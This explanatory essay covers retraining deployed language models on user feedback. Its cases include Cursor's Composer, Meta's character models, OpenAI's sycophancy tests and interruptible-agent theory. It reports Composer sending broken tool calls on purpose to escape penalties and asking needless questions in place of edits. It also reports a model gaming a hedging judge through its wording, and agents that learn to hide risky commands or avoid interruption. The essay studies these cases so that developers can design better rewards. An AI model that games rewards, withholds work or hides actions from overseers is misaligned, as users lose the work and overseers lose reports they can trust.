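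Other pressures to seek user approval remained. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users do what they came for, but that it also watches whether they return. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can remove thumbs ratings from training and still favour agreeable models when it chooses which one to release.

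OpenAI also began to test for harms related to sycophancy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations about mental health, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 experts. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that it uses live measurements to see how common a problem is, while its offline tests focus on near-worst cases. Those tests often begin with long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly.

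The two kinds of test can give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, compares the new main model with its predecessor in long conversations with simulated users. The share of acceptable messages about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. In live experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses, and it released the model while still looking for the cause of the discrepancy. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the results could both be right. The card includes scores for emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

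A reward can also have side effects that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. User feedback wasn't involved. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

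OpenAI had applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, but the habit spread to other conversations. OpenAI then reinforced it by reusing some of the model's responses as training examples. Giving each reward its own prompts, as Meta did, therefore doesn't guarantee that its effects will stay within those prompts. OpenAI found the cause by comparing responses to the same task with and without the creatures and checking which reward favoured the responses that mentioned them. A developer could test an approval reward the same way, by comparing responses with and without apologies, compliments or goodbyes.

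Developers can also use rejections without rewarding approval. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It had the new models answer those prompts, and a grading model with web access checked the answers for errors. The new main model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on these prompts. Users' complaints determined the prompts, but pleasing the user did not improve an answer's score.

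## Updating the deployed model repeatedly

A company that trains on rejections will usually want to repeat the process, releasing each new model, collecting feedback on it and retraining. This creates a closed loop, because the model's outputs determine which rejections arrive, and those rejections shape the next model. Once the shop's chatbot has learned to write "30 days", operators stop correcting the date. The new log then fills with complaints about the new version's mistakes and contains no feedback on answers that the model no longer gives.

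### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor runs an unusually fast loop for its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The code editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how the rewards should change the model's weights and updates them all.
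4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, which keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Rewards from real users are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues found they needed large batches to make progress. Training on an older version's data would make progress harder and raise the risk of over-optimisation.

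Small companies can't copy this because they collect outputs too slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose users reject 10% of a model's outputs and an update lowers that to 9.7%. The developer needs about 80,000 outputs from each version for that difference to be twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking it seriously. A company with 300 conversations a day would need nine months to collect that many from one version.

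In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may have prevented some of the complaints, regardless of code quality. In the loop, Composer also learned some ways to avoid bad rewards without writing better code.

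Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. The model could also be out of date before the user sees its work, for example if a task takes six hours and a new version comes out every five.

Cursor's later reports emphasise simulated work. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments built to resemble real sessions. The system keeps the data close to on-policy by sending new weights to the copies of the model that are generating solutions, even mid-task. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The training data for Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI, still included trillions of tokens from real sessions, recording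 how developers and agents work together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer reinforcement-learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor doesn't mention live updates in its announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.7, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running.

### Live loops at Meta and Taobao

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Meta aimed to increase engagement rather than reduce rejections. For each version, it sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare responses, trained reward models on the comparisons, and trained a new chat model starting from Llama 3.1. It then ran a seven-day A/B test.

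Seven of the eight versions increased both the number of people who engaged, by up to 8.8%, and how much they engaged, by up to 19.4%. Not all of these gains came from training on feedback, because Meta also added image generation during this period.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations rated its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised against the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% per update and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. A limit drawn from one failure may not suit other products, but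 any developer could easily check for over-optimisation by comparing two reward models trained on different data.

Meta tried predicting thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue, but used only two of these predictions, and only to help select training examples. One reason it did not use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning was that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Another reason was that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by activity, so a model could predict reactions well by recognising romantic role-play instead of judging the response.

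*AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Taobao updates the model daily by training it directly on users' clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates consistently raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. The test shows that fresh data help, but it was too short to detect slow drift.

### How small tilts add up

The best policy for a reward r gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant. Suppose the developer then makes this new policy the reference for the next round, and the reward stays the same. The second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after n rounds

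p(y) = ref(y) × exp(n × r(y) / β) / Z

where ref is the original reference policy. This is the result of a single round with β divided by n. Ten cautious updates with β = 1 therefore end in the same place as one reckless update with β = 0.1.

If a style, such as opening with a compliment, appears in 10% of outputs and has a reward advantage of 0.2β, each round multiplies its odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

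| Rounds | Share of outputs, reference reset each round | Share of outputs, original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 45% | 12% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |

A release test that compares each version with the one before would measure a rise of a few percentage points each time and might well pass them all. At five hours a round, ten rounds take about two days. This calculation is a reason to compare every new version with a fixed old one as well as with its predecessor. It doesn't predict how Composer behaves, because Cursor hasn't published which reference it uses.

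Tilts can add up without a reward model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourite from several outputs and the next model learns to imitate the picks. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. When they choose from K outputs, a round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so offering fewer outputs slows the process. Adding data from a fixed reference in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of that reference.

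Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) tested this kind of drift with DPO. They gave small models a slight trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained them repeatedly. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model. When each round continued from the last version and used it as the reference model, the trait grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting each round from the original model mostly eliminated this growth, and in the one exception the growth stopped after the second round.

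Real users are less consistent than the simulated ones, which were designed to prefer whatever the model had just become. The experiments also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. But the difference between continuing and restarting matches the formula's prediction. The responses stayed fairly coherent while the trait grew, so an ordinary quality check might not have caught it. Repeated imitation was much safer, as a trait grew in only 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from documents written by their predecessors.

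A habit can grow during training even if the reward model's input excludes it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. When a deployed model is updated repeatedly, earlier versions wrote those turns, so their habits can reach a new version through its prompts even if the developer restarted training from a clean copy.

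### Fewer faults, worse rejections

Suppose users reject every faulty output and 1% of the good ones. As the model improves, wrongful rejections make up a growing share of the total because there are fewer faulty outputs to reject.

| Share of outputs with a fault | Justified rejections per 10,000 outputs | Wrongful rejections per 10,000 outputs | Wrongful share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
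| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

If a developer checks a sample of rejections in the first year and finds that 92% are justified, that figure could be badly wrong by the third year. Real users also miss faults. If they notice only half of them, 66% of rejections are already wrongful when 1% of outputs are faulty.

Wrongful rejections do more harm when they all concern one kind of output, such as refusals. Suppose that 2% of good outputs are proper refusals, and that users reject half of these but no other good outputs. The number of wrongful rejections is the same as in the table, but a proper refusal now has a 50% chance of being rejected. Most rejections still concern real faults while the model makes many mistakes, but once only 1% of outputs are faulty, half of all rejections are complaints about proper refusals. The easiest way for the model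 to lower its rejection rate is then to stop refusing.

Developers who train on simulated tasks can make the tasks harder as the model improves, as Cursor did when Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems. With live data, they can only choose which requests to train on. Nie and colleagues first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average reward scores, but this over-represented romantic role-play fourfold, because long conversations score lower whatever their quality. They then switched to prompts on which the model's own responses received widely different scores. On these prompts, the model can do better than it usually does, at least according to the reward model.

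### When the loop settles

Repeated retraining may produce a model that further retraining doesn't change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions for this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

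Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ). The loop settles on a single stable model if

s < c / L

where s is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, c is the least curvature of the loss (how sharply it rises around its minimum), and L is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Every round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most s × L / c. If this is 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer.

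If it is 1 or more, the loop may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. A chatbot could alternate similarly if users complained about length when its answers were long and about missing detail when they were short, and each update overcorrected.

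The condition suggests two ways to stabilize the loop. One is to lower s by designing the product so that users would react less strongly to each change. Making the updates smaller doesn't change s. The other is to raise c by adding a penalty that grows with the distance from a fixed point, much like the KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy.

Nobody can check the condition for a large language model. It requires a loss with a single minimum and curvature everywhere, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false if users remember earlier versions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when these conditions don't hold, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute, and proves stability for a mixture of models instead.

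A stable model is the best one for the data that it causes, but another model might cause better data. Take a simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which a coin comes up heads with probability

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ

and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The average squared error is 0.188. If the model exaggerates and predicts 83%, the coin lands heads 77% of the time and the error falls to 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The two solutions are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model.

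Even the lower error may not be desirable, since the model achieves it partly by changing the coin. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could end up telling every customer that their money is on its way. If customers accepted this and stopped asking for dates, retraining on the log would produce the same chatbot, which would get few rejections while giving no useful answers.

### Experiments with repeated rounds

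Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the most systematic experiment on repeated rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A larger reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, labelled the pairs in place of people, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The researchers then trained a new reward model and then a policy.

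Collecting new data in each round reduced over-optimisation. After one round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it was still positive at that distance. The small reward model's scores also came closer to true quality, because each round trained it on responses from the previous policy. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

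Training the reward model on the data from all rounds gave the best results, but by the end this meant training on four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new data but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than using the newest data alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from the amount of data. That fits the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found, since one round here supplied only 1,000. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining them worked better when the reward models were larger.

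The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised early and did not recover, and their true quality averaged no more than zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the model that policy had started from gave steady improvement but couldn't correct the runs that had gone most wrong. However, restarting from the original model discards what the last policy learned and limits how much each new one can improve.

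The experiment used small models and labels that never changed, so it leaves out users' reactions to the new versions. Meta's records provide some evidence from a real product. Nie and colleagues tested reward models on batches of annotators' comparisons from four different months of 2024. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators.

| Reward model's latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
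|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within about a month. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters, the September reward model scored 50–51% on all later batches, about the same as chance. Adding each new batch to the old ones restored accuracy without reducing it on earlier data. The batches may also have differed in their prompts and tasks, so changes in the chat model may explain only part of the decline.

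Meta also trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, the policy trained on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. In a smaller study with simulated users, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on existing logs and then on feedback about its own new responses. The model improved in both rounds with every method tested.

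The results agree on fresh data, and restarting was safer than continuing in the two controlled studies. Meta restarts from Llama 3.1 for each version, but a company that releases a version every five hours would find this hard to do. It could keep a fixed reference in the penalty, restart every few weeks, or do both.

### People adapt to the model

Users change as the model is updated, for example by giving it harder work. Cursor builds its benchmark from its own engineers' sessions with the agent, and reports that tasks in the third version involve more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in the first. The engineers also increasingly delegate jobs such as monitoring experiments. Cursor selects the tasks, so the benchmark isn't a neutral sample, but the trend toward harder tasks is plausible. A model can therefore improve for years while its rejection rate stays the same,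 because people bring it harder problems. A developer that treats the flat rate as failure may abandon updates that work.

Experience also changes how people give feedback. With coding agents, denials come disproportionately from beginners and interruptions from experienced users, so the mix of feedback would shift as users gain experience, even if the model never changed.

Some people deliberately adapt to a deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues model loan applicants who change the features a bank's classifier uses, such as their number of credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, an operator who learns that a thumbs-down gets a new draft faster than an explanation does may start rejecting merely adequate drafts.

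People's preferences may also move towards the model's habits. Qiu and colleagues (2025), cited by Roe and colleagues, propose that models influence what users believe and that these beliefs then enter the training data of later models. Their evidence, which comes from data on past model changes and a simulation, is suggestive but doesn't measure how strong the effect is. If users come to like a style because they see it often, its reward advantage grows with every round and it spreads faster than in the table of compounding shares. If they get tired of it, the advantage shrinks and may reverse.

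To separate the effects of model updates from other changes over time, a developer can keep a small, random group of users on an old version for several months. Differences between this group and other users on the same day reflect the model and anything users have learned from it. Changes over time within the group must have a cause other than the updates. Weekly A/B tests against the latest version can't provide this comparison.

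### Loss of variety

A loop that keeps rewarding the same responses also narrows what the model writes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in their loop without reference data, the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the original model could reach. Progress depends on the model's outputs differing in reward, and each round removes some of the difference. In the end only the highest-scoring outputs remain. If users slightly prefer formal letters, the friendly ones eventually disappear, although many customers would have liked them.

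Feedback is also less useful when a model writes almost the same letter every time, because a rejection doesn't show which alternative would have been better and fresh samples repeat the rejected text. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the policies that continued from round to round became so predictable that further training achieved little.

Several methods restore variety. *DIVE* (2025) samples more responses to each question, reuses responses from all earlier rounds, and selects training pairs that differ from one another. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that mixing in real data only partly restores diversity, and proposes alternating between two rewards that represent users with different tastes. A shop could train on feedback from operators who like formal letters in one round and from those who like friendly ones in the next, but it would need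 to know which operators prefer which style.

Training doesn't always narrow the range of a model's outputs. During Composer 2's training, both the average result and the best of several attempts improved, so the model was finding new solutions as well as repeating reliable ones. That training used simulated coding tasks, where many programs can be correct and earn the reward. Roe and colleagues found that their models' wording at first became less predictable as a trait grew stronger, so measuring variety alone would not have revealed the drift.

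Corrections have an advantage over rejections when a model is updated repeatedly. A rejection can only make the model choose differently among things it already writes, but an operator who rewrites a letter adds text the model might never have produced. A developer who asks for a few corrections in every round therefore gets some examples that don't come only from the model's own output.

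## Avoiding rejection without fixing the fault

A model can lower its rejection rate by not answering hard questions. Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts replies to 1,000 customers, half with easy questions and half with hard ones. Operators accept 90% of the drafts for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. If the model answers everyone, operators accept 550 drafts and reject 450. If it leaves the hard questions to the staff, operators accept 450 drafts and reject 50. The rejection rate falls from 45% to 10%, but the model is no better at answering questions, and operators get 100 fewer usable drafts.

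If a developer gives 1 point for each acceptance and subtracts 1 for each rejection, the total rises from 100 to 400 when the model skips the hard questions. Training on this reward therefore favours the model that skips them.

### When an attempt pays

Let an accepted output earn a, a rejected one −b, and no output 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, an attempt earns on average

p × a − (1 − p) × b

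This is above zero only when

p > b / (a + b)

If declining a task scores zero and the reward for acceptance equals the penalty for rejection, a model gains on average from attempting a task only when its chance of acceptance is above 50%. If the penalty is three times the reward, that threshold is 75%. A developer who raises the penalty to get fewer rejections therefore also gives the model a reason to avoid more of the work.

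If doing nothing earns c instead of 0, the threshold becomes

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

When doing nothing is penalized as heavily as a rejection (c = −b), the threshold is zero, so any attempt with a chance of success is worth making. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) cites an extreme case of the opposite, in which a program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

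### Code suggestions that nobody asked for

Cursor set such a threshold on purpose for Tab, its code-completion model. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and frequent wrong suggestions are distracting. Sometimes nobody could guess the next edit, and Tab should then show nothing.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

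The alternative is a separate filter. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub's Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient method, the type of reinforcement learning also used in RLHF. Tab never has to output the probability that a suggestion will be accepted, although it presumably learns some internal estimate.

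The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the accepted suggestions were, so some of the improvement could have come from shorter and safer completions.

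This restraint is desirable because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing and loses almost nothing, so a reward of 0 for silence is about right. The developer can also base the threshold on what people gain and lose. If an accepted suggestion saves three seconds and a rejected one wastes one second, the model should show a suggestion only when its chance of being accepted is above 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. In customer service, a reward of 0 for silence would be too high, because a customer who asks about a refund and gets no answer loses something.

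A model can also be right to hold back when someone has asked it a question, if a wrong answer is worse than none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that the company Reflection trained on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The second formula gives a threshold of 50% for these rewards. At first the model rarely declined, so reinforcement learning had almost no instances of declining to reward. Reflection therefore started by training it on a set of examples in which two thirds of the responses declined to guess. Confident errors then fell during reinforcement learning, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same.

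Reflection first tried a five-level reward that gave partial credit for hedged answers. The model exploited it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording. A reward for honest restraint can therefore teach the model to change its phrasing instead of showing restraint.

### Composer's broken tool calls

Users ask Composer, Cursor's coding agent, to do work, so a response that contains none is a failure. But through Cursor's frequent updates from live feedback, Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad reward by doing less.

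Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. A call in the wrong format is invalid and does nothing. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, so it never received the negative reward.

If Composer has a 20% chance of success on a task, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call earns 0, because the example never enters the data. The broken call therefore gets a higher reward on average, even though it removes the user's 20% chance of getting working code.

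As with DPO, the probability that some responses lose must go to others, including ones missing from the data. Suppose Composer makes a real attempt at this task 95% of the time and accidentally sends a broken call 5% of the time. Most attempts fail, so training makes attempts less probable. If their share falls to 94%, the share of broken calls rises by a fifth, to 6%, although the batch contained no broken calls. The next batch has the same effect. Other kinds of attempt may also gain probability this way, but they lose it again when they fail, while broken calls can't lose any because Cursor never scores them.

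Whether this happens depends on the baseline. Policy gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, from each reward and reinforce only actions that score above it. If the baseline is the average over all tasks, say 0.1, attempts at the hard task fall below it by 0.7 on average, and training moves the model towards broken calls. If the baseline is the average for attempts at that task, −0.6, a success counts as +1.6 and a failure as −0.4. With 20% of attempts succeeding and 80% failing, these cancel (0.2 × 1.6 = 0.8 × 0.4), so training on the attempts does not, on average, move the model towards broken calls.

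In simulated training, a developer can estimate this second baseline by running each task many times. A live request usually gets one response, so the developer needs a separate model to predict how hard the task is. Jackson and colleagues don't describe Cursor's baseline.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets the same penalty as a failure, it earns −1 while a real attempt earns −0.6 on average. Trying is then the better choice whenever there is any chance of success.

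Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". The broken calls don't fit this argument well. Users who got one were probably annoyed, but that couldn't affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples.

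### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, since it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but hasn't published the new formula.

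A reward that encourages useful questions can also encourage useless ones. Suppose an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit earns −1, and making no edit earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance then earns −0.2 on average. If asking a question first would raise that chance to 80%, asking and then editing earns 0.6 on average. But even if the answer would add nothing, the model does better to ask and never edit, which earns 0, than to make the edit.

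Subtracting 0.1 for each question doesn't solve this. The useful question is still worth asking, with a score of 0.5, but a pointless question followed by no edit scores −0.1, which is better than −0.2. The developer also has to penalise the model for not doing work that the user asked for.

Reflection saw the same behaviour arise in another way. Some of Beam's training tasks had a simulated user, such as a customer who needed help, and the model had to ask for details that this user hadn't given. After this training, it also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations. It had carried over a habit from tasks where questions were necessary, much as Meta's chatbot carried its goodbyes into conversations that had only just begun.

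Reflection added two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions and self-praise. The other penalised withholding, including clarifying instead of answering and refusing without good reason. Reflection gave more weight to the flags that agreed best with human labels, and multiplied the reward by each grader's result. A grader that halved the reward would take 0.4 from a response that scored 0.8 for helpfulness but only 0.1 from one that scored 0.2, so the penalty is largest where a good general impression could otherwise hide the fault. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that needless questions became less common but gives no figures.

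The second grader matters because penalizing only questions could lead the model to guess. With both graders, the model can't avoid the penalty for asking by refusing instead, or avoid the penalty for refusing by asking.

Feedback can also teach a model to ask better questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interview people who wanted a website but couldn't specify it in technical terms. A simulated user could answer "DontCare" to any question, and the model's penalty was the share of its questions that got this answer. On the two parts of the specification used in training, the share of the user's requirements met by the final document rose from 60.6% to 62.8% and from 55.4% to 59.0%. It fell slightly on two of the three other parts. The interviews also became shorter during training.

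The gains are modest, but this reward makes a useful distinction between relevant and irrelevant questions, which Composer's did not. It penalizes a question only when the user considers it irrelevant, so the model has no general reason to ask more or fewer questions. The model could still lower the penalty by padding an interview with easy questions that the user does care about, and real users might stop answering long before a simulated one would.

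### Failures that a developer should discard

Cursor's original decision to drop invalid calls was defensible, because training data often contain failures that the model didn't cause, and counting them as the model's mistakes would corrupt the reward. In an audit for the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about 16% of a coding agent's early training runs contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent worked. After engineers repaired most of these faults, the error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

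*Avalon-M1* (2026) argues for discarding such runs. A developer can drop or repeat a session that the system loses, but if the system wrongly records a zero, the model learns from it as though it were a real result. The paper also shows why the cause of a failure can be unclear. Some agents ended their own sessions by trying to kill the program that executed their commands or by moving system libraries. Nothing suggests that they did this to escape a bad score, but if the developer drops every lost session, an agent that can crash the sandbox has the same loophole as Composer.

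Experiments with response lengths provide more evidence from language models. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the system cuts off any response that exceeds a length limit. Such a response usually lacks a final answer, and the developer can count it as wrong or leave it out of training.

*DAPO* (2025) argues against counting a response as wrong when it is cut off at the length limit, because the reasoning may have been sound up to that point. Leaving these responses out made training more stable and improved the results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found a drawback to each choice. When cut-off responses counted as wrong, overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy on finished responses dropped sharply. When cut-off responses were left out, accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but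 so did the share of responses that were cut off.

Other work found the same loophole. *Part I* (2025), which compared training techniques for reasoning models, found that models trained without the cut-off responses tended to write longer responses when the limit was 20,000 tokens. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that excluding more of the cut-off responses made lengths grow faster towards the limit. When the researchers excluded all of them, performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was more stable, and final performance was higher, when they excluded only the cut-off responses that showed no sign of a wrong answer or repetition.

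The right choice also depends on how tight the length limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that leaving out cut-off responses helped when the limit was short, but that counting them as wrong worked better at 32,000 tokens because the model learned to be more concise. In a failed run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many good responses were too long that leaving them out removed most of each batch. Learning stopped, and the remedy was to raise the limit.

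These results support discarding failures that the model couldn't have prevented and penalizing those it could. A badly formatted tool call should be penalized because the model could have prevented it, even if it looks like a technical fault in the log.

### When a person stops the agent

The rule is harder to apply when a person ends the work, for example by interrupting a coding agent. Suppose an agent has to clean up a database. It can work carefully, and users accept the result 70% of the time and reject it the rest. It can run a risky command in plain view, which works half the time. The other half, the user expects a problem and stops the agent. Or it can hide the same command in a long script, so that the user doesn't notice it and accepts the result. The table shows the average reward, with +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.

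| What the agent does | Stopped work discarded (0) | Stopped work penalised (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Runs the risky command in plain view | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buries the risky command in a script | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the developer discards stopped work, the risky command scores higher than careful work, because half of the command's outcomes disappear from the data. Penalizing stopped work puts careful work ahead. But it also doubles what the agent gains by hiding the command, from 0.5 to 1.0, because hiding it is one way to avoid being stopped.

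Users may also stop an agent for reasons unrelated to a fault. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents on web tasks in which the user interrupts with a new or changed request. Penalizing every interruption would penalize an agent for good work that the user no longer needed.

### Interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The person means to protect the robot, but accidentally changes its task by lowering the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside.

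They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as though they never will again. Some learning methods have this property. Many methods estimate the value Q of each action, and update the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + γ × highest Q of any next action

Sarsa: target = reward + γ × Q of the action that came next

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a person takes over and forces the next action. Q-learning ignores this, because its target uses the best action that the agent could have taken. Sarsa includes the forced action, so it learns that places where people interrupt are worth less, and avoids them. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one that the agent would have chosen itself.

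The proof requires a finite environment that the agent can keep exploring, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, but their probability can gradually approach 1.

Deleting the interrupted episodes doesn't solve the problem, because it can make the agent prefer the behavior that people interrupt. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which one path is worth 1/3 on average and another 1/2, ignoring a discount that applies equally to both. A person interrupts the first path whenever it is about to end badly, and the developer deletes those episodes. The remaining episodes make that path look worth 2/3, so the agent prefers it and people have to interrupt it more often. Discarding favored the risky database command for a similar reason.

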